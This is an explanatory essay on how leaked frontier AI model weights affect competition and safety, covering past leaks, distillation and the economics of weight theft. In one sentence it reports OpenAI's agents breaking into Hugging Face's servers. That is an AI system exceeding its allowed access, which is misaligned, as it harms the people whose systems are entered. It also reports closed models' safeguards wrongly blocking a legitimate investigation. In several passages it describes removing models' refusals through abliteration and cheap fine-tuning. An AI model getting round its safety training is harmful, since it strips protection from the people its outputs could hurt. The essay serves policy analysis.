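# How leaked frontier AI model weights change competition and safety

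## What leaves the developer when model weights leak

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each word that could come next. The weights are the factors in those multiplications. They start out random, so the model's output is gibberish at first. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the predictions more accurate. The weights stop changing when training ends, and everything the model can do, from translating a letter to finding a security flaw in a computer network, depends on them.

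Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the models' answers. A leak happens when a copy of the weights leaves the developer's control without authorisation, whether or not it becomes public. The recipient may be a rival developer, a customer, a state or a criminal group, and can run the model without asking the developer that made it (the owner). A leak can therefore change who is ahead in AI and how carefully people use a powerful model.

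### Expensive to make, cheap to copy

The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, about how to protect the weights of frontier models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. It cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years, a GPU-year being one graphics processor (the chip that does most AI calculation) running for a year. The resulting weights are a set of files, probably some terabytes in size, and a one-gigabit network line can transfer a terabyte in a little over two hours.

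Running the finished model costs very little by comparison. RAND put it below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are for 2023 models, and RAND expected later ones to be much larger, but weights are worth stealing because nearly all the expense comes before the files exist.

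The size of the weights gives the developer some protection, since several terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a page of design notes. But the developer cannot simply store the weights offline, because paying customers expect the model to answer at any hour. A theft could also go unnoticed for a long time, partly because the thief takes only a copy, so the developer still has the weights and its service runs as before.

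The owner also cannot recall a leaked copy. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers who publish a model on purpose cannot undo the release if serious harm follows, or make users install a repaired version. People who want to exploit a flaw have good reason to keep the version that has it. The same is true of a leaked copy that reaches the open internet. If a single recipient keeps the copy to itself, the owner's position is slightly better in theory, because a court might order a company within its jurisdiction to delete the files. Few states or anonymous criminals would obey such an order, and it would be hard to verify that every copy had been deleted.

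### Theft, leak, release, distillation and borrowed access

Headlines about "leaked" or "stolen" AI cover several different events, and in some of them the weights never move.

Theft is a leak in which someone deliberately takes the weights. The thief may be an outsider who breaks into the servers or an employee who walks out with a disk. Weights can also leak when an engineer sets a storage folder to public by mistake, or when a researcher or customer who received the files lawfully passes them on. Whether that last case counts as theft is partly a matter of taste, and the answer affects the count of known cases. For competition, how far the copy spreads is a more useful distinction than whether it was stolen. A state that steals weights will probably keep them secret, so only that state gains, whereas files on a public website are available to every rival at once.

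In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights itself. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have all released some models this way, and Chinese companies have embraced the practice. Both a public leak and an open-weight release make the weights available to anyone, so experience with released models is good evidence of what recipients can do with a leaked one. It is much weaker evidence of how much advantage a developer loses in a leak, because a developer that publishes weights chooses which model to release and when, and may be keeping a better one private.

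Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The copier asks the original many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The new model gains some of the original's abilities, but the original's weights stay with the developer. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*, from August 2026, describes this practice, and the source models reportedly include OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A developer can close the accounts used to ask the questions, but it can't recover answers the copier has already collected.

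Outsiders can also gain unauthorised access to a model that remains on its developer's servers. An employee of Elon Musk's company xAI left a private access key on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025), the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially adapted models, some of them apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla, and it still worked almost two months after a security firm first warned the employee. Criminals also sell this kind of access. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) describes "LLMjacking", in which hackers take over a company's paid access to a language model and resell it; investigators at Google saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. This is expensive for the victim, but cancelling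 the key ends it because the intruder has no copy of the model.

A headline about a leaked model can refer only to leaked documents about it. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that a badly configured website exposed nearly 3,000 internal Anthropic files in March 2026, including draft announcements of a new model. Rivals could learn from the drafts that the model existed and what Anthropic thought of it, but they could not run the model.

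### What a copy includes

Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model as much as their computers allow, without paying the owner. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on material they choose. This may be harmless, such as adapting the model to a company's paperwork, but Seger and colleagues warn that people with enough skill and computing power can use fine-tuning to add or strengthen dangerous abilities without oversight.

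Most of the owner's safeguards against harmful use are lost when the weights leak. Filters on questions and answers, account monitoring and checks on who the users are all run on the owner's servers, outside the model, so a copy of the weights does not include them. The copy does keep the model's refusals, because developers train a model to decline certain requests and that training is part of the weights. But removing refusals is an established practice. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, describes "abliteration", a process that makes a model stop refusing, and found more than 8,000 entries under that word on Hugging Face, the main public library of models. That count is weak evidence of how many distinct models there are or how well they work, but there is no reason to expect a leaked model's refusals to last longer than those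 of a published one.

Losing the ability to monitor use may matter more than losing the model's refusals. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and said that it had banned the accounts and used what it found to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic could see this activity because the model was running on a system it oversaw, and it would have seen nothing if the same people had been running their own copy. Running a model without the developer's filters also has legitimate uses. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in the summer of 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified Hugging Face's own investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models to finish the work.

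What else a recipient of leaked weights needs depends on what it wants to do. To use the model, according to RAND, it needs only computing power and the architecture, which is the plan of how the layers fit together. The architecture is a weak barrier because an engineer can memorize it, many staff need to know it, and a skilled recipient might work it out from the structure of the weights. Computing power is a harder constraint, but it limits how much a recipient can use the model more than whether it can use it at all. A group that wants a few thousand answers needs far less hardware than a company that wants to serve millions of customers.

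Someone who obtains leaked weights still lacks much of what is needed to build the next model, including the training data, the training code, the records of failed experiments, and the staff who know why the successful run worked. The recipient also has only the version that was copied and must make any further progress itself, while the developer keeps improving its model and will eventually replace it. A leak can therefore give a rival that wants to lead the field only part of what it needs, even if it gives a criminal who wants a capable assistant almost everything.

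### The known cases

Two authoritative counts appear to disagree. In 2024, RAND knew of one leak, or "arguably two", that had left a developer unable to take back a leading model of the day. In the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts guided, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

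Both can be right, because RAND was counting leaks and the later report was counting thefts. RAND's evidence was press coverage of Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Each developer had given its model to selected outsiders before copies appeared online, so nobody needed to break in. Neither case shows what happens when a competitor gets the weights of a leading closed model, one kept on its owner's servers.

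The nearest thing to a confirmed theft since then was a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. A month later it confirmed that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). In Taiwan, 林's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026) described the incomplete models as incomplete model weights. If the intruders took copies, this was a theft of weights. But the models were unfinished and belonged to customers, no report identifies any of them as a frontier model, and the culprits seem to have been ordinary criminals after money.

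The case is more useful as evidence of how hard theft is to detect. Fireworks' first notice, in October, said there was no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, but weeks of investigation with an outside security firm established that there had been. The intruders were criminals whom investigators could link to a known group. A state intelligence service would presumably take more trouble to hide, and an owner that discovered such a theft might choose not to announce it. The public record may therefore omit some thefts, so the lack of a confirmed one is less reassuring than it sounds.

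The best-known developers do not seem well protected against state-backed hackers. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or below the third of RAND's five levels of security for weights. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* explains that this level may stop criminals but not sophisticated state-backed hackers. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that the Financial Times relied on two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify its report. The Financial Times did not allege that anyone had taken the weights.

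### Lead and race

A developer's lead is the time its nearest rival would need to match its current model. If one company finishes a model in January and its closest competitor, working alone, would match it in September, the lead is eight months. In practice nobody can measure the lead this precisely, because a rival may have caught up in one kind of work and still be behind in another. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight model Kimi K3, says that K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats some of them at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

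A lead matters for safety because precautions take time. Testing a model for dangerous abilities may take weeks, and fixing the problems found may take longer. A company with an eight-month lead can spend three months on this work and still be first, but one with a one-month lead has to choose between completing the work and being first. The choice depends on how much being first is worth. If the second company will earn nearly as much as the first, there is little reason to hurry. Competition becomes a race when being first is worth so much that developers trade safety for speed.

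A leak affects safety through this mechanism in four steps: a recipient obtains a copy, the copy saves it time, the owner's lead shrinks, and one or both of them change their precautions. Any step can fail. A recipient without enough processors may save little time. A criminal group may save a great deal of time without reducing the owner's lead, because it was never competing to build the next model, although it can now do more harm. An owner that does not know about the theft has no reason to change its behaviour, even if little of its lead remains. An owner that does know might cut its tests short to regain its lead, or it might decide that a lead others can copy in an afternoon is not worth cutting tests for.

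## What rivals and customers do with a leaked model

Three leaks have made a developer's weights publicly available: NovelAI's image model in October 2022, Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, and a Mistral model called "miqu" in January 2024. They are the best direct evidence of who adopts a leaked model and how quickly. None of the three would count as a frontier model today. Meta used about 70 times as much computation to train Llama 3.1, released in 2024, as to train the original LLaMA, and miqu performed worse than GPT-4 in early tests. The leaks therefore tell us more about how recipients behave than about how valuable a leading model would be to them.

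### NovelAI's image model, October 2022

NovelAI began in June 2021 as a subscription service that helps people write stories. In 2022 it further trained Stable Diffusion, an openly available model that turns written descriptions into pictures, on a large collection of anime-style images. It opened the new image service on 3 October, and on 6 October hackers broke into its server and published the model and its training code. People who had been paying $10 to $25 a month could now make the same pictures on their own computers for free. About a week later, Analytics India Magazine reported that people were sharing the copy across the internet.

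Many of the recipients were in China. According to *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023), China had no domestic image generator at the time, and government policy, language and payment systems kept residents from using foreign ones. The leaked copy spread quickly on Chinese social media, along with tutorials on how to run it. Because these users had never been able to buy a subscription, the leak did not replace one.

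Zhang and colleagues treated the leak as a natural experiment, an accident that affects one group but not a similar one. They collected 197,068 orders placed between January 2022 and February 2023 on Mihuashi, a Chinese website where people commission pictures from freelance artists. NovelAI's model drew only anime images and was unlikely to do wallpapers well, so they compared orders for full-length anime characters with orders for wallpapers before and after the leak.

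The price of a character drawing fell, but orders rose so much that artists earned more in total. Zhang and colleagues reported that the average price fell 64%, orders rose 121% and revenue rose 56%. Those three figures cannot all be right, because charging 36% of the old price on 2.2 times the orders would leave revenue about a fifth lower. They seem to have read changes in logarithms as percentages. Converted to percentages, their estimates are a price about 47% lower, about 235% more orders and about 76% more revenue. The study compares only two kinds of picture, though, and if another image tool had become popular in China in the same weeks, Zhang and colleagues would have attributed its effects to the leak. They also inferred that people used the model from the changes in orders, without observing anyone using it.

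After the image generator leaked, artists who had registered before the leak won about 97% of the orders, so newcomers with the free model did not take over the trade. Most of the growth came from people buying cheap pictures for personal use, while commercial orders changed much less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that buyers still needed an artist to revise the picture after each round of comments. If they are right, the leaked model was most useful to people who already had customers and skills that complemented it.

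Seven weeks later, NovelAI was still trying to get copies taken down. Hugging Face's public list of legal demands, *takedown-notices*, includes a NovelAI complaint dated 22 November 2022. At the end of that month, Anlatan, the company behind NovelAI, told GitHub that it had caught a user distributing its model and code for the second time. NovelAI also accused the developer of a popular free program for running Stable Diffusion of stealing its code, although Analytics India Magazine reports that the developer had published the code before NovelAI used it. Later, when it had newer models to sell, NovelAI published the weights of its oldest anime model for research and personal use.

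### Meta's LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It published the code for running them but gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. On 3 March someone put the weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to each other, and a link soon appeared on the message board 4chan. The source was presumably an approved applicant or someone who got the files from one.

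The models were attractive because they performed well for their size. Meta reported that the version with 13 billion weights beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most language tests. The largest version was competitive with the best models Google had described. The smaller ones also cost little to run, so hobbyists could use the leaked files. On the day of the leak, a user proposed adding the download link to Meta's instructions, and by the next day copies were on Hugging Face.

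On 6 March, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove its copies of the weights, and on 20 March it asked GitHub to remove a program that downloaded them from elsewhere. Both sites complied, but BitTorrent has no central host that can delete a file. On 18 July, four and a half months after the leak, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 and allowed many commercial uses. Meta may have been planning an open release anyway, so the timing does not prove that the leak changed its policy.

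After Meta's LLaMA leaked, some commentators expected more convincing spam, while others welcomed a capable model that ordinary people could run and study. One early result was Alpaca, a Stanford University recipe for training the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions. At modest cost, it gave the model abilities comparable to those of one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Stanford may well have obtained its copy lawfully, since Meta had invited academics to apply for access, but once the recipe was public, anyone with a leaked copy could follow it.

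### Mistral's "miqu", January 2024

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model called miqu on Hugging Face without naming its developer. An anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day. The accompanying notes gave the same instruction format that Mistral's models use. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* describes early tests in which miqu mostly equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, and came second only to GPT-4 on one benchmark.

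The name suggested "Mistral quantized". Quantizing a model means storing its weights as shorter numbers so that it fits on a smaller computer. VentureBeat reported guesses that Mistral itself had leaked the model, since it had a habit of releasing models unannounced, or that an employee or customer had. Within days, without waiting to find out, another user had converted the files back to the usual number format, which is easier to train further.

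On 31 January Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that the model was his company's and blamed the leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", in a post that TechBriefly (2024) reproduces. This rests on Mensch's word, and a company might rather blame a customer than its own staff, but the account fits his admission that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly".

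Mensch also said that the model was old. Mistral had hurriedly retrained Meta's Llama 2 for its first customers, and the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner recognise its model. He left a comment under the files on Hugging Face suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not ask the site to take them down. He said in his public statement that Mistral had made good progress since.

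Mensch could probably joke because Mistral had already moved on to newer models. NovelAI's product leaked three days after it went on sale, and the company pursued the people who copied it. An owner probably cares most about a leak while it is still selling the leaked model, though this is only a guess based on a few cases.

### Who took up the copies

In all three cases the model spread within days, and the people known to have used it were mostly hobbyists, researchers and, if Zhang and colleagues' inference is right, freelance artists. No large rival developer is known to have used one of these models. This is only weak evidence that rivals would leave a leaked model alone, because a company able to compete with Meta in 2023 could train its own model comparable to LLaMA and had little to gain from an illicit copy. A company that did use one would also have had good reason to hide it.

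In a more recent leak, on 31 March 2026, Anthropic mistakenly included a debugging file in a routine update of Claude Code, its programming tool. The file pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of source code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that within hours people had copied the code to GitHub and were analyzing it. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the cause was human error in packaging the release, and that no outsider had broken in. According to 9to5Google, the archive did not seem to contain any model data, so competitors could study how Anthropic had built the tool around Claude but still had to pay to use Claude itself.

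### Rivals' appetite for models they cannot download

Distillation offers better evidence of what rival developers want, because it is a way to get some of a closed model's abilities without its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had found Chinese AI companies doing this on a large scale, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, summarises the complaint as illegal extraction of Claude's capabilities in breach of Anthropic's terms. Despite the word "theft" in the title, the companies did not take Claude's weights.

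The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI have since made a similar accusation, warning that AI companies based in China were distilling American frontier models (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 9 September 2026).

Both accusations come from interested parties. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and the United States government regards China as its main technological rival. Chat logs can also show that thousands of accounts behaved alike without proving what their users did with the answers. But the scale Anthropic describes would be hard to explain as ordinary use. The 16 million exchanges average about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts, which a busy programmer could reach alone. An operator who wanted many answers without drawing attention to any one account would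 have reason to divide the work this way.

A leaked copy would make this much easier for a company willing to go to such trouble. If each of the sixteen million exchanges came to a thousand tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens. At RAND's figure of under half a cent per thousand for running a 2023 model, a company with its own copy could generate them for less than $80,000. It would not need false accounts, which can be closed partway through. It could also record the probabilities that the model gives to every possible next word, which are more useful for training another model than the finished text alone. A newer model may cost more to run, but the company would avoid just as much trouble.

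Distillation campaigns are good evidence of demand and of a willingness to break a developer's rules, but whether the same companies would use stolen weights is conjecture. Opening an account under a false name breaks a contract, and the legal status of the model's answers is disputed. Knowingly using stolen files is a crime in many countries, and a company that sells abroad would risk its foreign business by doing so.

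### Precautions that fall away

A leaked copy comes without the filters, monitoring and user checks that run on the owner's servers. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue against publishing the weights of the most capable models. They point out that once people download a model, its developer can also no longer limit how fast they use it, investigate abuse or withdraw the model.

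The refusals that remain in the weights are cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Another group did something similar with only about a hundred training examples. These are old results on models much smaller than today's best, and retraining a frontier model would cost more. But even a price a thousand times higher would be $200,000, a tenth of one per cent of what RAND cited for training Gemini Ultra. Any recipient with the hardware to run such a model could probably afford it. The original LLaMA lacked this obstacle because Meta had not yet given it the training in which developers usually teach a model to refuse.

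Refusals can also weaken by accident. Toh and Jain cite work by Qi and colleagues, who found that further training on harmless material can damage a model's safety training. An insurance company that adapted a leaked model to its claims forms might therefore make it less cautious without noticing. The same can happen to a paying customer who uses a developer's fine-tuning service, and researchers have removed a closed model's protections through such a service. In that case, however, the developer may detect the change and can withdraw the altered model.

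A company with a leaked model could replace much of what is missing by writing its own filters, keeping records of what its staff ask, and testing the model before relying on it. Companies that use open-weight models lawfully can do the same, and many have good reasons to, because their clients ask about safety, their reputation suffers when something goes wrong, and a regulator or insurer may want to see the records.

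A company that uses a leaked model in secret loses most of the usual reasons to use it carefully. It cannot gain a reputation for careful use of a model it cannot admit to having. A paying customer that misuses a model may quickly lose its licence, but this company has no licence to lose. Careful use is also more difficult, because the company cannot ask the owner for a corrected version or report a fault, and it cannot hire outside testers without telling them where the model came from. If it tests the model itself, the owner's lawyers could use the records as evidence.

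Recipients will still take some precautions for their own sake. A bank running a leaked model does not want it to make bad loans or reveal account details, and a state intelligence service will carefully control who can access its copy. After a public leak, a few recipients may also take precautions out of conscience. But recipients have much less reason to guard against harm to strangers, such as victims of fraud committed with the model, because those strangers are unlikely to find out which model was involved.

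After a leaked model has been copied a few times, even a careful user may not know whether they have it. In a Hugging Face discussion, *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, a user asked whether an image model contained NovelAI's leaked weights, because they wanted to avoid building on them by accident. The model's maker had merged several models, blending their weights into one. The maker replied that the result might contain the leaked weights, but that they had forgotten which models they had used. They promised to use only untainted models next time, but declined to redo this one because that would be expensive. A user would also learn little about this blend by testing the original NovelAI model.

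### Two customers and one leaked model

Competition gives even a reluctant company a reason to use a leaked model. Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same service, and either can download a leaked model that would improve its work. If only one uses it, that firm wins business worth 10 and the other loses 6. If both use it, the effects cancel out. A firm that uses the model also faces an expected legal penalty, *p*, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss if caught. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing 40 is an expected penalty of 4. The numbers are invented for illustration, and each cell gives A's result first.

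| | B uses the copy | B does without |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses the copy** | −*p*, −*p* | 10 − *p*, −6 |
| **A does without** | −6, 10 − *p* | 0, 0 |

Each firm considers what it would gain by using the leaked model if its competitor does not use it, and what it would gain if its competitor does. Both gains depend on the penalty for using it.

| Expected penalty | If the competitor does without | If the competitor uses it | Result |
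|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Using brings 6, abstaining 0 | Using brings −4, abstaining −6 | Both use it |
| 8 | Using brings 2, abstaining 0 | Using brings −8, abstaining −6 | One uses it |
| 12 | Using brings −2, abstaining 0 | Using brings −12, abstaining −6 | Neither uses it |

At a penalty of 4, each firm does better by using the model, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore use it and end up with −4, though each would have had 0 if neither had used it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The firms could promise each other not to use the model, but each would have a reason to break the promise, and it is hard for a competitor to detect a model running on a firm's own computers.

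The penalty accounts for all of that loss. Without it, both firms would still use the model and would finish at 0, where they started. In this example, a weak penalty therefore makes both firms poorer without deterring either from using the model. It may still be worth having for other reasons, such as compensating the owner.

A penalty of 8 is more than the 6 a firm loses by falling behind, so a firm does better to abstain if the other already uses the model. But it is less than the 10 a sole user gains, so one firm will still want to use it. The stable outcome is one user and one abstainer, assuming each firm can see what the other is doing. If they choose in secret, there is also an equilibrium in which each firm uses the model with a probability of one half. In that case, both use it a quarter of the time, and each loses 3 on average.

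Neither firm uses the model if the penalty exceeds 10. One firm uses it if the penalty is between 6 and 10, and both do if it is below 6. This pattern assumes that a firm gains more from being the only user than it loses from being the only one without the model, which won't be true in every business. Suppose instead that the only user gains 6, while the only firm without the model loses 10, perhaps because clients leave a firm that falls behind and rarely come back. At a penalty of 8, a firm would then use the model only if it believed its competitor was using it. Both might abstain indefinitely, or a false rumour could lead both to start.

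The NovelAI leak is also a reason to question the assumption that the benefits cancel out when everyone has the model. On Mihuashi, the artists' total revenue seems to have grown because cheaper pictures attracted new buyers. If both firms in the original example used the model and each gained 3, a penalty of 8 would leave each with −5, which is better than the −6 from being left behind. Both would therefore use it, even though the same penalty previously kept one firm out.

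An individual who uses a publicly leaked model probably faces a very low expected penalty. NovelAI's known complaints went to websites and to people who distributed the files, and a freelance artist in China had little to fear from a foreign company's lawyers. A large firm is easier to sue and has more to lose, but its use of the model may also be easier to hide because it can keep the work on its own machines. In the game, a small firm with few assets therefore has more reason to use a leaked model than a large, visible firm does, even if the model would help both equally.

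### Whether to test the model first

The same table can describe a choice about safety. Suppose A and B both have the leaked model and must decide whether to test it before using it. If only one firm skips the tests, it starts sooner and gains 10, while the other starts late and loses 6. If both skip them, neither gets ahead. *p* is now the expected accident cost to a firm that uses an untested model, instead of the legal penalty.

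If that cost is 4, both firms skip the tests, even though both would be better off if both had tested. If it is 8, only one firm tests, and if it is 12, both do. A firm may know that testing is sensible and still skip it because it expects to lose more by starting late than by having an accident.

Whether a firm tests a model therefore depends on how much of the damage it expects to bear. Suppose that skipping the tests causes expected damage of 12, but two-thirds of it falls on other people. Each firm then counts only the remaining 4, and both skip the tests. If each had to bear the full 12, both would test. A paying customer bears much of the damage it causes, because injured clients can sue it and the developer can cut off its access. A firm secretly using a leaked model may bear less, since its victims would first have to discover that the model existed. A firm could therefore test a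 licensed model but not an equally dangerous leaked one.

The owner may already have tested the model, which would make the recipient's own tests less important if the copy is of a finished model and the recipient leaves it unchanged. The owner's tests are much less useful if the model leaked before they were complete, or if the recipient has trained it further. The owner may also have judged the model safe to offer only with filters and monitoring, which don't come with the copy.

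A legal penalty for using the model would not make the two firms any more likely to test it, because they would face the penalty whether they tested or not. A higher penalty can reduce the number of firms that use a leaked model without making the remaining ones any more careful. If test records could help convict them, the penalty might even make them less likely to test.

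## How much time a leaked model saves its recipient

A leaked model reduces its owner's lead only if it saves time for a rival. The time saved runs from the day the recipient has the copy working to the day it would otherwise have had a model as good. If a rival gets a stolen model running in March and would have matched it on its own in September, it saves six months. A criminal group could never have trained such a model, so the time it saves runs until somebody would have published one.

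A leaked model can save its recipient at most the number of months the recipient was behind. The recipient's computing power determines how much it can do with the copy in that time. Each month saved is worth more if the model can speed up AI research, because more research then gets done in a month.

### Models already on sale

A company that can buy access to a model gains no time by stealing it, although it might save money or avoid the owner's monitoring. A leaked copy is more useful to people the owner refuses to serve, and to developers who want to retrain the model in ways the owner does not allow. But both groups could instead wait for an equally capable open-weight model, and recently the wait has been short.

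In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch combines the results of many tests into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not outscored it by more than chance could explain. If the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the closed one, the lag would be six months.

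The true lag may be longer still. Some developers seem to tune their models to well-known public tests, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analysed 17 tests, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Part of that difference could be an artefact, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where faulty set-ups can lower their scores.

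Government testers have reached figures in the same range. In April 2026 the US government's AI testing centre judged the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to be about eight months behind the American leaders, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The article suggested that Kimi K3 had since closed much of the gap. Britain's AI Security Institute measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that leading open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On a similar measure in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag was six to seven months by October 2026.

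These lags measure gaps that open-weight models have already closed. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 matched it on several tests about 4.3 months later, in January 2025. A thief needs to know how long open-weight models will take to match a model stolen today, which nobody can measure yet. AISI says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that it saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

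Competitors may take longest to catch up just after a developer finds a new way to improve its models. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* describes a cycle in which one company jumps ahead and the others then work out how it did so. It finds that the time open models take to catch up has halved with each generation, but *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap has grown since R1 appeared. The trend is uncertain because the two analyses use different tests and different measures of the gap, but both suggest that the average lag is a poor guide to the value of any particular model.

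A copy also loses value as the model ages. Suppose open-weight models will match a closed model six months after its release. A thief who has a copy running on release day saves six months. A thief who takes it four months after release and needs another month to set it up saves only one month. Another government might pay more than $100 million for a stolen model, but in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that it would be worth so much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

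### Models the public has not seen

In a post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee argues that several reasons for stealing a frontier model are weak. A thief could not make much money by selling public access, because the owner has more processors and lower costs per customer. The weights would also reveal little about how to build a better model, unless the owner had trained the model on internal research documents and the thief could get it to repeat them. Even then, someone skilled enough to steal the weights has probably stolen those documents too.

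Misuse is a stronger motive for theft. Banerjee also sees real value in stealing a model before its release if it can speed up AI research. Banerjee's example is a future OpenAI model, used only inside the company, that makes research five times as fast. A country that was behind could use the stolen model for its own research and might pull ahead.

Suppose a model speeds up research fivefold, and a rival would need a year to build one as good. A copy saves the rival that year, as would a copy of any other model with a one-year lead. But during that year the owner can do five years' worth of research at the old pace, while a rival without the copy does one. With the copy and enough computing power, the rival can also do five. The theft is therefore worth much more if the model accelerates research, even though it saves the same number of months.

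Stealing a model before its release also saves more time than stealing it afterward. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, notes that leading models spend months inside their companies before release. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and that it did not plan to release for months. If a company tests a model for three months before release and open-weight models match it six months after release, a thief who takes it at the start of testing saves nine months. The commentary concludes that a country that wants to reach the leading edge, rather than follow closely behind, would have to take internal models.

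A company that automates its research may also keep its best model private for longer, because selling access would give competitors the same help. Open-weight developers would then have no public version to study or distil, and could take much longer than four months to produce an equivalent. The four-month figure is therefore good evidence of the time saved by stealing a publicly available version of Claude or ChatGPT, but poor evidence for models their developers use only internally.

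### What it costs to run the copy

Developers can get better answers from a model by spending more on training it. They can also use more inference (running the finished model) on each question, for example by having the model write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that if progress comes mainly from more inference, weights become less valuable to steal, because the thief still has to pay for the inference.

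Ord's rule of thumb is that using ten times as much computing power for inference improves a model about as much as using five times as much for training, so a hundredfold increase in inference would be worth about 25 times the training. Suppose training stays at the level of GPT-4 while inference grows a hundredfold. A thief would avoid only the cost of training a GPT-4, which Ord says falls about fourfold each year, and would need a hundred times the usual computing power for each answer to match the owner's results.

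The appendix to Ord's paper gives an approximate formula for the total computation a model uses:

total ≈ *N* × *D* + *d* × *N* × *I*

*N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of tokens in the training text, *d* the number of answers the model gives, and *I* the number of tokens it produces for each answer. The first product covers training and the second covers inference. The full formula has another term for later rounds of training. For a model like GPT-4, Ord suggests a trillion weights, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer. With those numbers, we can work out how much of the total a thief avoids by not training the model.

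| Answers needed | Tokens per answer | Inference compared with training | Share of total computation that theft saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | one ten-thousandth | 99.99% |
| 1 million | 100,000 | one hundredth | 99% |
| 10 billion | 1,000 | equal | 50% |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 100 times | 1% |

Ord is right about a recipient that wants to serve a whole country. It would save only about 1% of the cost by stealing a model that needs a hundred times the usual inference. But a group that needs a million answers still avoids 99% of the cost. Some purposes require far fewer answers. For example, someone who wants instructions for making a weapon no longer needs the model once it has produced them.

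The same model weights can perform much better with more computation. AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind trained to play the board game Go, had a rating of 5,185 when it could search thousands of possible continuations before each move, but 3,055 when it played from its weights alone. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. Someone who stole the weights but lacked the computing power to search would have had a player about as strong as a human professional, but much weaker than DeepMind's.

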